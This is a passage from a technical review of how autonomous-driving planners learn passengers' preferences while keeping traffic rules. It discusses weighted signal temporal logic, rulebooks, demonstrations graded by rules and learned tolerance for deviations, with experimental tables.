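People's inconsistency also limits the accuracy of any method. Karagulle and colleagues asked the stop-sign questions twice and found that every method was less accurate for people who answered less consistently. If someone repeats an answer 80% of the time and is equally unsure about every pair, even the best possible method would predict their answers correctly only about 89% of the time.

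### The guarantee and the evidence

For one participant, the study also tested whether each method would prefer a lawful drive to an unlawful one at the stop sign.

| Training pairs | Weighted STL | Bradley-Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs of lawful drives | 100% | 40% | 31% |
| The same, plus 50 pairs of a lawful and an unlawful drive | 100% | 87% | 100% |

The 100% for weighted STL follows from the logic, which scores lawful drives above zero and unlawful ones below. The figure would be the same with any participant's weights, or even with random ones, so the test only confirms that the program works as intended.

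The 40% and 31% figures are experimental results for one person and one scene, and both are below the 50% that guessing would give. This may be because cars that don't stop have smoother speed profiles, and the answers about lawful drives had taught the models to favour smoothness. Adding unlawful examples corrected most of this, but a perfect score on 50 test pairs doesn't guarantee that a model will judge another pair correctly.

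An engineer could get the same protection more simply by discarding every drive that breaks a rule, much as Phan-Minh and colleagues' hand-written filter removes unsafe candidates, and ranking the rest with a Bradley-Terry reward. Karagulle and colleagues didn't test this combination. Since the methods ranked lawful drives about equally well at the stop sign, the main advantage of weighted STL may be convenience. A single formula holds both the rule and the preference, and existing software can search for a drive that maximises its score.

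The guarantee also depends on how well the formula captures the traffic rule. The published stop-sign rule requires the car to stay halted until the recording ends, which suits short clips. In a longer recording, a car that stops properly and then drives on would break it. Even a correct formula depends on the car's sensors. If they miss a pedestrian, the condition "while someone is on the crossing" evaluates to false, and a car that drives straight through satisfies the rule.

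The study also did not build a controller that drives with the learned weights. The logic ensures that a lawful drive ranks above an unlawful one, but the planner still has to find a lawful drive and the car has to follow it. A simulation like Siebinga and colleagues' would therefore be as necessary here as it is for a reward from IRL.

### What the answers leave open

Multiplying all the outermost weights by the same positive number changes no ranking, so the overall scale is undetermined, as in IRL. Karagulle and colleagues deal with this by restricting every weight to between 0 and 1. If any weights fit the answers, some weights in that range do too.

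The ratio of the weights can also remain undetermined. Suppose a person prefers A to B at the stop line. Weights (0.4, 1) and (0.9, 1) both fit this preference. A new drive with margins (1.5, 1.2) scores 0.6 under the first weights, below A's 0.8, but 1.2 under the second, above A's 1. The fit can't distinguish between the two pairs of weights until the person compares A with the new drive. Like Soft-TAC, it also can't measure the strength of a preference.

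More questions would narrow the range, but Karagulle and colleagues found that even 50 pairs could overwhelm participants. They plan to choose questions actively. Learning the formula's weights may take many answers, since each moment covered by "always" or "eventually" can have its own weight. This allows the formula to represent someone who cares more about the start of braking than the end, but also gives it far more weights than the two in the stop-line example.

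### Searching for the best weights

Random search may miss the best weights. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, turn the search into a problem for which standard solvers can prove that an answer is optimal. The difficulty is that a formula with several layers multiplies unknown weights together. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums,

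$$\log \min(w_1 m_1,\, w_2 m_2) = \min(\log w_1 + \log m_1,\; \log w_2 + \log m_2),$$

and the solver looks for the logarithms of the weights.

Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, but even a lawful drive may have some negative margins. Under the rule "stop before the line or turn off before it", a drive might have margins of −2 and 3. The maximum comes from the 3 whatever the weights are, so the method can delete the other branch without changing the score. For a drive that breaks the rule, the method deletes the positive branches and works with absolute values. Karagulle and colleagues prove that these steps do not change the best weights.

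They also generated motion from learned weights, which the 2024 study hadn't done. A simulated robot had to cross a square area through one of two regions while avoiding a forbidden zone. Weights learned from five comparisons produced one path, flipping one answer produced another, and reversing all five produced a third. This shows that the weights can change the path a planner chooses, but the robot was a simple moving point, so the experiment is far from a test in traffic.

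The second application uses Formula 1 results from the Monza circuit. The formula combines starting position, laps completed, lap times, pit stops and the gap to the car ahead. Karagulle and colleagues learned weights that reproduced the finishing orders of 2021, 2022 and 2024, then tested those weights on the 2025 race. Accuracy is the share of pairs of cars placed in the right order. The figures for random search are averages over 1,000 repetitions.

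| Cars and formula | Random search, training | Random search, test | Solver, training | Solver, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only, full formula | 86.7% | 82.5% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| All cars, full formula | 81.2% | 78.8% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Finishers only, no lap times | 86.7% | 82.5% | 93.9% | 81.7% |
| All cars, no lap times | 81.3% | 78.9% | 90.2% | 64.7% |

The solver always fits the training races better, but it beats the average random search on the 2025 race in only one of the four cases. Karagulle and colleagues attribute the drop in the last row, from 90.2% to 64.7%, to overfitting. The guarantee of optimality applies only to the training data, and even the training results may not be optimal because the solver stopped after four hours in these experiments.

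A finishing order is a measured result, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the method learns preferences. It does show how much the interpretation of the weights can depend on the sample. Among finishers, starting position was the most important part of the formula and completed laps the least. With all cars included, lap times were the most important and completed laps the second most.

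### Which rankings a rule can express

The studies so far assume that some choice of weights can match any ranking a person has in mind. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, examine when this is true. One of their examples joins two margins with "and" and ranks four drives with margins (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). Of the 24 possible rankings, they list seven that the weights can produce, but working through every ratio of the two weights gives only six. None of the six puts the first and last drives in the top two places, so the weights can't represent someone who prefers either extreme to a compromise.

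Joining two copies of the rule with "or" leaves its legal meaning unchanged, but each copy has its own weights, so the new formula can produce all 24 rankings. Joining them with "and" adds just as many weights but no new rankings, because the minimum of two minimums is still a minimum. An engineer can therefore use "or" to change which preferences a rule can represent without changing what it permits.

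Rewriting the formula can't let its weights rank an unlawful drive above a lawful one. With three lawful and two unlawful drives, the weights can produce at most $3! \times 2! = 12$ of the 120 rankings. This restriction is the safety guarantee, and it means that a driver who really prefers rolling stops will give an answer the formula can't fit.

For the robot task, Karagulle and colleagues tested whether adjusting the weights could put 12 generated paths in any order. The result was inconclusive. Their test can confirm that every ranking is possible but can't rule it out, and several of the paths were nearly identical. They proved that the same formula can rank at least one set of 45 signals in any order, although a real robot may be unable to follow all of them.

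A formula that can produce every ranking of a set of drives can fit any consistent set of answers about them, even random ones. It therefore needs the same test on held-out answers as any other flexible reward.

### When every option breaks a rule

Sometimes no lawful drive is available. Suppose a car has to pass a cyclist who has fallen near the edge of the lane. It can cross a solid line by 1 metre, or stay in its lane and pass half a metre closer to the cyclist than the rules allow. If each metre of violation has the same weight under both rules, the scores are −1 and −0.5, so the car passes too close. Weights learned from comparisons between lawful drives contain no information about which violation is worse.

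Rulebooks handle conflicts between traffic rules by ranking the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed them for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule comes with a measure of how badly a drive violates it. If keeping clear of people ranks above staying in lane, the car will move as far out of its lane as it must to keep clear of a person.

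A rulebook that sets priorities among traffic rules can leave some pairs of rules unranked. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), one rule can have priority over another, be equivalent to it, or be incomparable with it. The top two of the six rules in its example are incomparable, so if one drive is better on the first and another is better on the second, the rulebook doesn't rank either drive above the other.

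Rulebooks and weighted STL complement each other. Society has a strong interest in how the serious rules are ranked, and a passenger's taste shouldn't decide whether the car endangers a cyclist. But a passenger could reasonably settle the cases the rulebook leaves open. One could use a rulebook to discard the worse drives, then rank the remaining ones with weights learned from that passenger's answers.

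### Scoring demonstrations against rules

*Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses written rules to grade demonstrations, so that even bad ones are useful for learning. The user draws a graph showing which rules depend on which others. For a task with three rules, avoiding obstacles might come first, reaching the goal second and being quick third. The method converts this order into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a demonstration's grade is the weighted sum of its robustness values. The method assigns this grade to every state in a demonstration that obeys the hard rules, while a demonstration that breaks one affects only the states where the violation happened.

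On an 8 × 8 grid with holes to avoid, the method needed five demonstrations of mixed quality, compared with 800 optimal ones for a form of maximum entropy IRL. On a 5 × 5 grid it needed three, compared with 70. In a simple task where a car has to get up a hill, it needed two or three, compared with 10 to 20. The method needs fewer demonstrations partly because the written rules already specify the goal and obstacles, which IRL has to infer. None of the tests involved traffic or a person's driving style. The weights come from the user's graph, so they aren't learned preferences.

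Using a sum also weakens the protection against rule-breaking. A demonstration that breaks the obstacle rule by 0.1 and satisfies the other two by 1 gets a grade of about +0.27, so the states where it broke the rule would earn a positive reward. Puranic and colleagues guard against this during training by checking the hard rules separately and ending an attempt as soon as it breaks one.

### Learning how much deviation a driver tolerates

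Menner, Berntorp and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Learning for Data-driven Calibration of Model-based Statistical Path Planning*, start from four requirements for a drive: follow the centre of the lane, keep to a nominal speed, limit acceleration and keep a safe distance. They treat deviations as normal and learn their typical size. For requirement values $y$ and actual values $h$, the model is

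$$y = h + v, \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, R),$$

where $v$ is the slack and the covariance matrix $R$ describes how much slack the driver tolerates. A small entry on the diagonal means that the driver rarely departs from that requirement. The other entries show which deviations go together, such as slowing down when traffic is close.

*Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning* (Menner, Berntorp and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, using four drivers. In the 2020 study, five people each drove around a simulated oval track for 30 minutes, half of that time alone and half among seven slow cars. The nominal speed was 50 km/h. The last column of the table shows how fast a planner with each driver's parameters took the bends.

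| Driver | Minimum distance | Safety time | Tolerance for speed deviations | Typical peak sideways acceleration | Planner's speed in bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 m | 4.1 s | 13.1 | 2.7 m/s² | 34 km/h |
| 2 | 13.6 m | 7.0 s | 27.0 | 1.5 m/s² | 25 km/h |
| 3 (trained test driver) | 5.9 m | 3.2 s | 1.6 | 7.3 m/s² | 49 km/h |
| 4 | 8.5 m | 5.9 s | 19.0 | 2.8 m/s² | 29 km/h |
| 5 | 6.4 m | 6.4 s | 23.7 | 3.4 m/s² | 29 km/h |

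The planner starts with parameters fitted to all five drivers and gradually moves towards the individual driver's own. For parameters such as minimum distance, the personal estimate has half the weight after five minutes of driving and 97% after 30 minutes. The planner for Driver 3 took the bends at 36 km/h before it had any personal data, 41 km/h after five minutes and 48 km/h after ten. This method resembles the hierarchical model described earlier, except that the weights follow a fixed schedule and don't depend on how much drivers differ.

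In Menner and colleagues' method, as in weighted STL, learning can't remove the safety rules, because the planner's constraints handle collisions and the fit doesn't change them. Unlike weighted STL, the method learns from demonstrations, so a difference remains between how people drive and how they want to be driven. Clumsiness can also look like tolerance. For example, Driver 5 failed to reach 50 km/h on the straight and strayed far from the lane centre, which could reflect a relaxed attitude or trouble with the simulator.

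Menner and colleagues also tested the planners on circular tracks and concluded that they generalise well, since all of them slowed down as the circles became tighter. For Driver 3, however, the speed fell only from 49.7 km/h at a radius of 500 metres to 48.2 km/h at 25 metres. On the 25-metre circle, that speed produces a sideways acceleration of about 7.2 m/s², roughly twice what the same planner produced in the bends of the original track. The driver had reached such values at times, but the recordings don't show whether the driver would accept them as a passenger throughout a tight bend. Menner and colleagues themselves expect motorway driving to need a separate set of parameters.
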